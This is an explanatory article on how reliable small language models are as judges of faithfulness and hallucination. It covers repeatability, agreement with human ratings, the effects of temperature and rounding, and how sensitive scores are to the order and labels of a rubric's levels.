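# How reliable are small language models as judges of factuality and hallucination?

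## What does a small judge do, and how is its reliability measured?

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates text. It receives instructions, the text and often a source document, and it returns a score or a verdict. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots, select training data and count hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that a source does not support. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, and in reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct answer for comparison. To check for hallucinations, a judge normally grades one text at a time, with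 the source document in the prompt.

"Small" refers to the number of parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns in training. The cutoff is a convention. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) set it at 14 billion parameters and tested 16 judges from 0.6 billion upwards, including versions of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4. Judges with up to 4 billion parameters ran on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the largest needed two. Some small judges are general-purpose models that work from instructions alone (prompted judges), while others have been given extra training in judging.

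The main attraction of small judges is their low cost. A checker has to go through a text statement by statement, so even a short text needs many checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, describes a well-known test in which a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts. The checker compares each fact with five documents, which makes 130 to 205 checks per biography. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a web page that ranks fact-checking models, put the price of one run through its test set at up to $100 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models on local hardware.

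Laddha and colleagues add that text sent to a hosted judge leaves the local network, that hosted judges are slow, and that a provider can change the model without telling anyone. Such unannounced changes are a serious problem for measurement. A team that records a hallucination rate of 8% in March and 5% in June needs to know that it used the same judge both times, and it can be sure of this if it ran the judge from the same downloaded weights.

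### Faithfulness, factuality and the word "consistency"

A text is faithful to a source if the source supports everything in it. Suppose an article reports only that Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and a summary adds that she won the chemistry prize in 1911. The addition is true, but it makes the summary unfaithful because the article doesn't support it. Factuality depends on whether the text is true of the world. If an article wrongly places Mount Everest in India, a summary that repeats the mistake is faithful but false.

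A judge of faithfulness has everything it needs in the prompt, but judging factuality without a document requires knowledge stored in the model's weights, where a small model has less room. Retrieving documents on the subject and checking the text against them converts this harder task into the easier one, which is why *MiniCheck* treats both as a single operation. The result depends on the quality of the retrieval, because a true statement looks unsupported if the search finds nothing relevant.

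"Consistency" has several meanings in this research. Dataset builders often use it to mean faithfulness, as in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which defined it as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source". In ordinary speech, a consistent judge gives the same score twice, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measures this as self-consistency. Zheng and colleagues use the word for whether a judge picks the same winner after the two answers swap places. Readers therefore have to check which property "high consistency" describes in a paper on judges. It is clearer to use "faithfulness" for support by a source and "repeatability" for the same score on the same item under the same prompt.

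### From word overlap to GPT-4

Before language models could judge, researchers scored summaries mainly by word overlap. ROUGE, a measure from 2004, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. A summary can share nearly all its words with a good one and still contain the wrong name, so overlap is a weak guide to hallucination. In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the variant ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.115 with human ratings of faithfulness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Neural metrics trained for evaluation came next and did better, with one of them, UniEval, reaching 0.446 in the same comparison. Then in 2023 two papers, *G-EVAL* among them, established the practice of prompting a language model to judge. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of the quality to rate and got a correlation of 0.507,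 against 0.386 with GPT-3.5. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on the better of two answers 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Both of these results are for GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, and the MT-Bench result concerns general preference between answers, which depends only partly on accuracy.

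Hallucination researchers still use ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L and a model judge with the labels of three people, who marked 200 short answers to search-engine questions as correct or not. The judge scored 0.723 for agreement with the people, and ROUGE-L scored 0.142. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, which probably widened the gap. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, so the result supports model judges over word overlap but doesn't show whether small open models would do as well.

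Early results for small judges were poor. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, as a prompted judge. It broke the required answer format in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the two answers swapped positions, it picked the same winner in at most 16.2% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4 with the default prompt. Models of this size have improved a great deal since. In the 2026 tests by Laddha and colleagues, every judge of 3 billion parameters or more gave a readable verdict over 98% of the time, though on the simpler task of marking an answer right or wrong when given the correct answer.

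### A complete judge prompt

A prompt for judging faithfulness needs a task, a source, a text, a scale and an instruction about the form of the reply. A complete one can be as short as this:

```
Rate how faithful the summary is to the source. Judge only whether
the source supports what the summary states. Do not use outside
knowledge. Ignore style, length and anything the summary leaves out.
```

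SOURCE
The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane
swimming pool in September. A survey in March put the cost of roof
repairs at about 2 million pounds. Councillor Ana Reyes, who voted
against the closure, asked for a public meeting before then. The
council has not set a date for one.

SUMMARY
The council voted to close the Mill Lane pool in September because
roof repairs would cost about 2 million pounds. A public meeting
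will take place before the closure.

SCALE
5 = The source supports every statement in the summary.
4 = Only a minor detail lacks support.
3 = One main statement lacks support.
2 = Two or more main statements lack support, or the source
    contradicts one.
1 = The source supports little or nothing in the summary.

Reply with one JSON object and nothing else. Copy any unsupported
words from the summary into the first field, or leave it empty. Put
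a whole number from 1 to 5 in the second.
{"unsupported": "...", "score": N}
```

The scale is an anchored rubric, in which each score has a written description. JSON is a plain-text data format that a program can read directly, so the score can go straight into a table. In this example, the promised public meeting is unsupported because one councillor asked for it but the council has not scheduled it. That suggests a score of 3. The word "because" is also unsupported, since the source reports the cost of repairs but doesn't give it as the reason for the vote. A strict reader would count this as a second unsupported statement and give a 2, while a lenient reader would accept the inference. Careful people disagree over cases like this, and their disagreement affects any test that compares a judge with people.

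Published prompts vary a good deal around this pattern. Laddha and colleagues had the judge give each summary four scores in a single reply (coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance) and described only the ends of the scale, as "very poor" and "excellent". Tiwari had judges score general answer quality from 0 to 100, with a description for each of five ranges. Liu and colleagues had the model write a list of evaluation steps, added the list to the prompt, and then had the model rate one quality at a time.

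They also changed what happens to the answer. A judge that has to print a whole number often settles on the same one, and the resulting ties hide differences between texts. Before printing anything, though, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including each score. G-Eval multiplies every score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

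If a judge gives a 10% probability to a score of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, its printed answer will most likely be 4, and the weighted score is 4.2. These probabilities were not available from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking for 20 answers to each item. Anyone who runs a small judge locally can read them directly.

Many uses need a yes or no, so an analyst picks a cut-off, such as treating scores of 4 and 5 as faithful. The choice is easy to overlook, but raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 would reclassify a summary whose only flaw is a wrong middle initial from faithful to hallucinated.

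### Repeatability and agreement with people

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same score to the same item under the same prompt. Tiwari measured repeatability by running two small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three times on each of 300 answers and counting the answers that got the same score every time. The standard deviation across the three runs showed how much the scores varied. To measure agreement with people, which is a separate property, the study had nine human raters score the same 300 answers without seeing the judges' scores, and used the average of their scores as the reference.

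A judge can be repeatable without agreeing with human ratings. For example, one that answers 4 to everything is perfectly repeatable but useless. However, a judge whose scores vary widely at random cannot follow human ratings closely, even if its average score is accurate. Repeatability is also much easier to measure because it requires no human labels, so it is tempting to report it on its own.

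### The measures of agreement

When both the judge and the people give scores on a scale, the common measures are two correlations. Pearson correlation shows how close the paired scores come to a straight line. Write s for the judge's score on an item and g for the human one, with s̄ and ḡ for their averages:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(g − ḡ) / √( Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)² )

The result runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it measures only order. The lowest score becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and tied items each get the average of the ranks they would occupy. Suppose people give four summaries 20, 40, 60 and 80 points out of 100, and a judge gives them 70, 72, 75 and 99. The order is identical, so ρ is 1, but r is 0.86 because the judge's first three scores are within 5 points of each other and the fourth is 24 points higher.

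Neither figure shows that the judge's average is 79 and the human average 50. That gap may not matter for deciding which of two summarisers is more faithful, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many summaries are faithful. For that purpose, Tiwari also reports the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's scores and the human scores, and the signed bias, which shows whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than humans.

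The obvious measure for yes-or-no labels is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human's. Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as is usual with hallucinations. For example, if 90 of 100 summaries are faithful, a judge that always answers "faithful" has an accuracy of 90% but misses all 10 summaries that contain hallucinations.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of hallucinated items the judge catches and the share of sound items it passes. Here the judge catches 0 of 10 and passes 90 of 90, so its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. One can also report the two kinds of error separately, as the miss rate (the share of hallucinated items the judge passes as sound) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound items it flags).

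Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement, p_o, and removes the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is the judge's rate for each label times the people's rate, summed over the labels. The judge labels 100% of cases "faithful" and the people label 90% that way, which gives 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9. For "hallucinated" the product is 0 × 0.1 = 0, so p_e is 0.9. The observed agreement, p_o, is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

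Compare a judge that does some work. It catches 6 of the 10 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 faithful ones.

| Measure | Always answers "faithful" | Catches 6 of 10, wrongly flags 9 of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 |

The useless judge has higher accuracy than the working judge. Kappa also has a weakness, because it varies with the share of hallucinated items, so kappas from datasets with different shares are not directly comparable. If half the summaries contained hallucinations and the working judge kept the same miss and false alarm rates, its kappa would rise from 0.41 to 0.50, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 75%.

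These measures also diverge in real results. Laddha and colleagues converted summary scores into yes-or-no labels using a cut-off of 4. Across four qualities, including faithfulness, the 3.8-billion-parameter judge Phi-4-mini matched the human label 71% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.09. Its Spearman correlation was 0.375, so the scores carried some information about the summaries' order, most of which was lost at the cut-off.

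How ties are handled can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of formula. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agrees with human experts 85% of the time when ties and verdicts that changed after the answers swapped positions are excluded. Including them lowers that figure to 66% and agreement among the experts from 81% to 63%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

### Three datasets that recur

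Much of the evidence on small judges comes from a few collections of human labels. One of these, SummEval, contains 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, faithfulness (which SummEval calls "consistency"), fluency and relevance. The expert scores for faithfulness are concentrated near the top of the scale, with 12 of the 17 system versions in the results averaging above 4.8. A correlation with these scores therefore depends heavily on a few bad summaries, much as accuracy did in the example of the 100.

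LLM-AggreFact pools existing datasets so that each example has a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets, which cover news summaries, dialogue, science and healthcare. Nearly all the claims are sentences that models wrote while doing a task, without errors planted by researchers. LLM-AggreFact is the usual benchmark for comparing prompted judges with entailment checkers, which are models trained specifically to classify whether a document supports a claim.

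*RAGTruth* (2024) presents nearly 18,000 responses from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with retrieved documents in its prompt. Annotators marked hallucinations in the responses down to the individual words. According to *LUMINA* (2025), a later paper on hallucination detection, the responses come from six models, including Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-4, and cover summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into prose; 15,090 are for training and 2,700 for testing. LLM-AggreFact has since added RAGTruth as its eleventh dataset, so a judge's results on the two are not independent.

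## Does a small judge give the same score twice, and does that show it is right?

A small judge running on one machine can score very consistently. Tiwari ran two such judges three times on the same answers, and each gave identical scores in all three runs for more than 90% of the answers. But neither judge's scores followed the human ratings closely.

### Where variation between runs comes from

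Much of the variation is deliberate. The software normally picks each token by a weighted random draw from the model's probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Low temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at zero the software always takes it. Take the earlier example of a judge split 10%, 60% and 30% between scores of 3, 4 and 5. At temperature 1, three runs produce the same score only 24% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises to 78% and three runs match 49% of the time. At zero, the judge should print 4 every time.

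A judge doesn't always give identical results at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two hosted OpenAI models of undisclosed size, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the same pair. Temperature zero reduced these disagreements but did not eliminate them.

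The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Models often run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the order of addition can change a total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after 0.0027 is added.

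A graphics card splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. On a hosted service, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, named this as the primary reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). It also published code that makes results independent of batch size, and serving software has begun to adopt it, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

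Rounding changes a verdict only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the leading token had a probability of 49.75% in one run and the runner-up 43.91%. In another run, both had about 46.65%, with the runner-up slightly ahead. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects on probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that is nearly certain of a score will therefore repeat it, but its score may change when two options are almost equally likely.

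Models the size of a small judge have this problem too. Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero on mathematics and coding tests, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points in BF16, and 0.25 points or less with 32-bit arithmetic. For a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the standard deviation in BF16 was 9.15 points on one mathematics test, because one changed token early on can change everything after it. None of these models was judging text, but a judge that prints only a number should likewise vary less than one that reasons first.

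A judge can give the same score every time when it runs on fixed local hardware. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) prompted each judge 100 times and found no variation in locally run open-weight judges at temperature zero, according to the summary in Yorke (2026), *Behind Aggregate Scores*.

A new version of the judge model can also change the scores. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, to rank the same ten models, and the two judges ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs differently. Ayyagari planned a similar comparison for Google's Gemini Pro, but the older version became unavailable on the platform during the study. Downloaded weights avoid this problem if the serving software and settings also stay the same.

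### Two repeatable judges that agreed poorly with people

Exact repeatability is the share of items that get the same score on every run. Tiwari also reports the standard deviation per item. For R runs with scores J₁ to J_R and average J̄, it is

SD = √( Σ(J_r − J̄)² / R )

If a judge scores one item 70, 70 and 75 and another 20, 60 and 90, the standard deviations are 2.4 and 28.7. A test of exact repeatability counts both items as failures, regardless of how much the scores vary.

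The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards. It answered 100 questions three times each, 20 on each of five subjects: factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave each of the 300 answers a score out of 100, and the table compares their scores with the average of the nine people's scores.

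| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability over three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Mean standard deviation per item | 0.277 | 0.395 |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Pearson correlation, factual questions only | 0.592 | 0.678 |
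| Mean absolute error, factual questions only | 25.8 | 19.5 |

Llama-3-8B was the more repeatable judge and had the larger errors. Its scores differed between runs on only 8 of 300 answers, but those changes were large. The mean standard deviation of 0.277 over all 300 answers works out to about 10 points on those eight, which is what you would get if one run scored an answer 22 points away from the other two. Qwen2.5-7B changed its score on 23 answers, by about half as much on average.

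Overscoring made up 92% of Llama-3-8B's total error and 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's, as implied by their mean absolute error and signed bias. The two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so checking one against the other would have given false reassurance. Answer length explained little of their disagreement with people. When Tiwari controlled for it, the correlations with people moved only to 0.265 and 0.364.

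Both judges were much better at ranking answers to the factual questions, which are the closest to hallucination detection. On mathematics the correlations were 0.026 for Llama-3-8B and 0.506 for Qwen2.5-7B, and on reasoning both were at or below 0.13. But the average error on factual questions was about the same as on the whole set. Such a judge could help identify the weaker of two factual answers, but a fixed pass mark would let through many answers that people had scored below it.

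These numbers may not generalise far. All the answers came from one very weak model, and if most of them were bad, the narrow range of quality would itself have lowered the correlations. Each subject had only 60 answers. If these were independent, the usual approximation would give a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.74 for a correlation of 0.592, but they came in threes and so were not fully independent. Both judges date from 2024. The rubric covered clarity and instruction following as well as correctness, and the judges had no source document to check against.

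The human ratings are also unusual. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, which is very high for nine people scoring open-ended answers on a 100-point scale. Disagreement among annotators is therefore unlikely to explain the judges' poor results, but annotators rarely agree this closely.

Tiwari's repeatability figures are hard to interpret because the temperature isn't stated. The judges ran through Ollama, a program for running models locally, and Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives a default temperature of 0.8. If that default applied and each run made a fresh random draw, both judges must have put nearly all their probability on a single score for most answers. At temperature zero, or with the same random seed each time, near-perfect repeatability would be expected and would reveal little about how the judges' probability was spread across scores.

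### How much a fixed judge varies at temperature zero

Ayyagari ran a larger study of repeatability alone, using hosted judges with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their makers don't publish parameter counts, so none can be treated as a small judge. Ten models each answered the prompts once, and the judges evaluated those stored answers ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges decided which of two answers was better. On MT-Bench, they scored single answers from 1 to 10.

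On Arena-Hard, two runs on the same comparison disagreed 0.13% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on either pairwise benchmark was 9.71%, for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

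In a pilot with 80 prompts, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no usable verdict because they hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching one. Ayyagari attributes this to the model getting stuck repeating itself, probably because it had the smallest possible allowance for reasoning. The main study forced replies into a fixed structure, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were then usable for every judge on every benchmark.

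Ayyagari did not test what caused the variation, but lists rounding, hardware differences and the routing of requests inside some models as likely explanations. The platform may also have returned stored replies to some repeated requests. If so, the true variation would be larger than measured, and the stored replies could explain part of Haiku's near-perfect result. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku was a better judge than Sonnet 4.5 or only a more consistent one.

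Yorke found much more variation in GPT-4.1, another hosted model of undisclosed size. The test compared two models of nearly equal strength on 500 prompts, so close calls were common. Across three identical runs at temperature zero, the overall score stayed between 52.8 and 54.0 out of 100, but 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between runs. When Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions, only 5.6% changed. However, the share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which left less room for verdicts to change.

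### A judge that gives everything 70

A judge that gives every text a score of 70 is perfectly consistent, and it can also do well on some measures of accuracy. Suppose people give four summaries 40, 60, 80 and 100. The human average is also 70, so the judge has no signed bias. Its mean absolute error is 20 points, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 18.6 in Tiwari's study. But its scores contain no information about which summary is better, and with a pass mark of 60 it would pass every hallucination. Its correlation with the human scores is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

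It is also possible to work out how much random variation costs a judge that does carry information. Think of each score as a stable part, which is the average the judge would give over many runs, plus a random part. Let q be the correlation between two runs over the same items. If the random part is unrelated to the items' quality and equally large on every run, then

correlation of one run with people = correlation of the stable part with people × √q

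If q is 0.5, a single run's correlation with human ratings can't exceed 0.71, however good the stable part is. If q is 0, the scores are pure noise.

How much the variation matters depends on its size compared with the differences between items. A judge whose scores vary by a point or so on a 100-point scale might almost never repeat a score exactly and still have a q close to 1. Tiwari's judges varied so little that their weak correlation with people must come almost entirely from the stable part of their scores, rather than from noise.

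### What averaging several runs can and cannot fix

Averaging reduces the random part. If a judge's stable score for an item is wrong by b points and single runs vary around it with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of an average over R independent runs is

b² + σ²/R

If a judge scores an answer 20 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 6 across runs, its typical error (the square root of the expression above) is 20.9 points for one run and 20.1 for the average of nine. Tiwari's accuracy figures already use the average of three runs, and Llama-3-8B's scores were still 23 points too high.

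Averaging repeated scores can make a judge look very reliable. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model of undisclosed size, scored 20 solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory problem five times each. Its agreement with itself was 0.748 for single scores and 0.937 for averages of five, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second figure follows from the first by the standard formula for averaging, Rq / (1 + (R − 1)q), where q is the agreement for single scores and R is the number of scores averaged. The formula doesn't take into account whether the scores are correct, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are.

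*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) did check judges against human labels, on a task close to hallucination detection. Prompted judges marked summaries as faithful or unfaithful in three separate runs with random sampling. On a measure of agreement between runs that, like kappa, corrects for chance, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.33 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. These judges have well over 14 billion parameters, but the pattern fits the formula. Llama had the most noise to remove, and most of its errors remained after the vote.

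Turning sampling off should make each judge give the same score every time, but it did not improve accuracy. Llama scored 58.4% and Qwen 79.2%. Haldar and Hockenmaier interpret this as a loss of performance, though both figures are within one standard deviation of the single-run averages.

Repeated runs at temperature zero mostly give the same score, so averaging them adds little. For a local judge that outputs only a score, the probability-weighted score that Liu and colleagues used takes less computation than repeated runs, and it equals the average of infinitely many runs at temperature 1. It doesn't replace repeated runs when the judge reasons before scoring, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning written in that run.

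Averaging over many texts also makes the overall score more stable. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, which is much larger than a small judge, scored 9,045 items five times at temperature 0.7. The score varied between runs for 10% to 14% of items, but the overall score for each tested model moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hallucination rate can be just as stable across runs and still be far from correct.

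Systematic errors can have ordinary causes that rerunning the judge won't fix. Ollama documents a default context window of 2,048 tokens, which is too short for many source articles. If the setup drops part of an article to make it fit, the judge may wrongly flag the same supported statements on every run. Judges can also use a scale differently. On the same MT-Bench answers, Ayyagari's four judges gave average scores from 7.64 to 9.58, and rerunning them would not close that gap. We need human-labelled examples to find out which judge is closer to the truth and how much to correct its scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues.

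## How much do scores depend on the way the rubric is written?

Small judges don't reliably place a text at the same level when a rubric keeps its written descriptions but changes their order or labels. A summary that fits the description "one main statement lacks support" should get that level whether the rubric calls it 3, C or iii, and whether it lists the levels upwards or downwards. When the same five descriptions appeared in reverse order, Qwen3-8B gave a different score to 46% of the texts it judged.

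### What the descriptions are for

A rubric that gives only a criterion and a range, such as "faithfulness, 1 to 5", leaves the judge model to determine what separates a 3 from a 4. Anchors, which describe each level, let the developer define the difference. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open language models, describes every level so that the team would know what each score meant, although it cites earlier evidence that scores from ranges without descriptions may follow human scores more closely. For some criteria, even human experts struggled to apply the finer levels of a five-point scale, so the team used yes-or-no rubrics instead.

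Descriptions of score levels seem to work best when they refer to something a reader can find in the text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied rubrics for essay cohesion and answer wordiness, and found that judges came closest to human raters on levels described this way. Where a level's meaning depended on the raters' own conventions, such as marking learners' essays against what other learners write, every language model judge differed from the human raters in the same direction. In the faithfulness rubric shown earlier, a reader can find a contradiction between summary and source, but the line between a "minor detail" and a "main statement" is closer to a convention, and two teams of annotators could easily draw it in different places.

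### The same descriptions in a different order

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the evaluated text fixed and changed only the prompt. The judge received a task description, the text and a rubric describing five score levels, then wrote feedback followed by a score. The baseline rubric listed the levels from 1 to 5. Four variants kept the same descriptions. Two of them changed the order, listing the levels from 5 to 1 or at random, and the other two replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. None of the variants altered the scoring standard, as an instruction to be strict or lenient would.

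Two measures compare a variant with the baseline. Write s for an item's baseline score and s′ for its score under the variant. Over n items,

flip rate = (number of items where s′ ≠ s) / n

mean absolute deviation = Σ|s′ − s| / n

Li and colleagues ran five judges at temperature zero. Only one of them, Qwen3-8B, is small. The others were Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Small-24B, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size is undisclosed. The table gives results for two of the judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 human-scored model responses with a separate rubric for each task.

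| Rubric | Flip rate, Qwen3-8B | Flip rate, GPT-4o | Spearman with people, Qwen3-8B | Spearman with people, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels from 1 to 5 (baseline) | – | – | 0.509 | 0.567 |
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 46.2% | 23.6% | 0.522 | 0.584 |
| Levels in random order | 34.9% | 22.6% | 0.483 | 0.595 |
| Letters E to A | 30.5% | 18.2% | 0.484 | 0.563 |
| Roman numerals | 33.0% | 16.5% | 0.481 | 0.575 |

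Most of the flipped scores moved by one level. With the levels listed from 5 to 1, 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores flipped, and the mean absolute deviation across all scores was 0.53. The average flipped score therefore moved by 0.53 / 0.462 = 1.15 levels, which means at least 85% of the flipped scores moved by exactly one. This helps to explain why the judge's correlation with human scores hardly changed, and even rose a little, since the new borderline scores were about as good as the old ones.

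The small gain did not carry over to other data. On FLASK, which has 2,001 responses with human scores, Qwen3-8B's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.49 when the rubric listed its levels from 5 to 1. MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, with 320 responses each, have no human scores in this study, so Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1's scores as the reference. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.60 on MT-Bench and from 0.66 to 0.55 on Vicuna Bench. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as descending order or letter grades, which helped some of the larger judges. But Qwen3-8B's correlation was lower than with the ordinary rubric in 15 of the 16 combinations of variant and benchmark.

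Changing a rubric can alter the measured hallucination rate even when the correlation stays steady. Suppose a judge gives 100 summaries fifty 5s, thirty 4s and twenty 3s, and scores below 4 count as hallucinated. The measured rate is 20%. If reordering the rubric turns half of the 4s into 3s, the rate rises to 35%, though the ranking of the summaries barely changes. Li and colleagues found that changing the order and labels left most judges' overall score distributions roughly the same, but Qwen3-8B's shifted more.

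Reference answers had a stronger effect. When the prompt included an example answer marked with a score from 1 to 4, Qwen3-8B and two larger judges tended to give the evaluated text a similar score. An example marked 5 did not have this effect, and it led to some of the highest agreement with people. Li and colleagues began the study after they added one example of a 4-point response to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant and the scores of unrelated responses shifted.

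Li and colleagues compared each variant with the baseline, but they did not compare the baseline with a second run of itself. Some of the 46% is therefore probably ordinary variation between runs. Their finding that larger judges are more robust is also hard to interpret, since larger judges might only be more repeatable. There were exceptions to that finding too, and the highest flip rate in the study was 51.9%, for Qwen3-32B on MT-Bench with Roman numerals.

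### Picking a score by its place in the list

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a multiple-choice question. A judge might pick an option partly because of its position in the list, but ordinary scores can't reveal this. For example, if a judge chooses the last option 40% of the time, that may be because that option is correct for 40% of the texts.

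Their method, balanced permutation, separates the two explanations. It presents a five-level rubric in ten orderings, five that rotate the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, and so on) and five that rotate the descending list (5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5, and so on). Each score then appears twice in each position. If a summary deserves a 4 and the judge follows the descriptions, it will pick the 4 in all ten orderings, and so will pick each position twice. Over the whole dataset, such a judge will pick each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the texts are, so any systematic departure from 20% comes from position.

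Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight models, two of them small (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They used the two chatbot benchmarks, part of SummEval, and 96 stories from HANNA that people had rated for six qualities. The first two columns of figures below show how often each judge picked the first and last positions on SummEval. The other columns show how much the Pearson correlation with human ratings changes when scores are averaged over the ten orderings instead of over ten runs of the standard ordering. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero.

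| Judge | First position | Last position | Change on SummEval | Change on HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | +0.050* | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | +0.035* | −0.004 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.083* | +0.075* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.011 | +0.076* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.027* | +0.070* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.018* | +0.021 |

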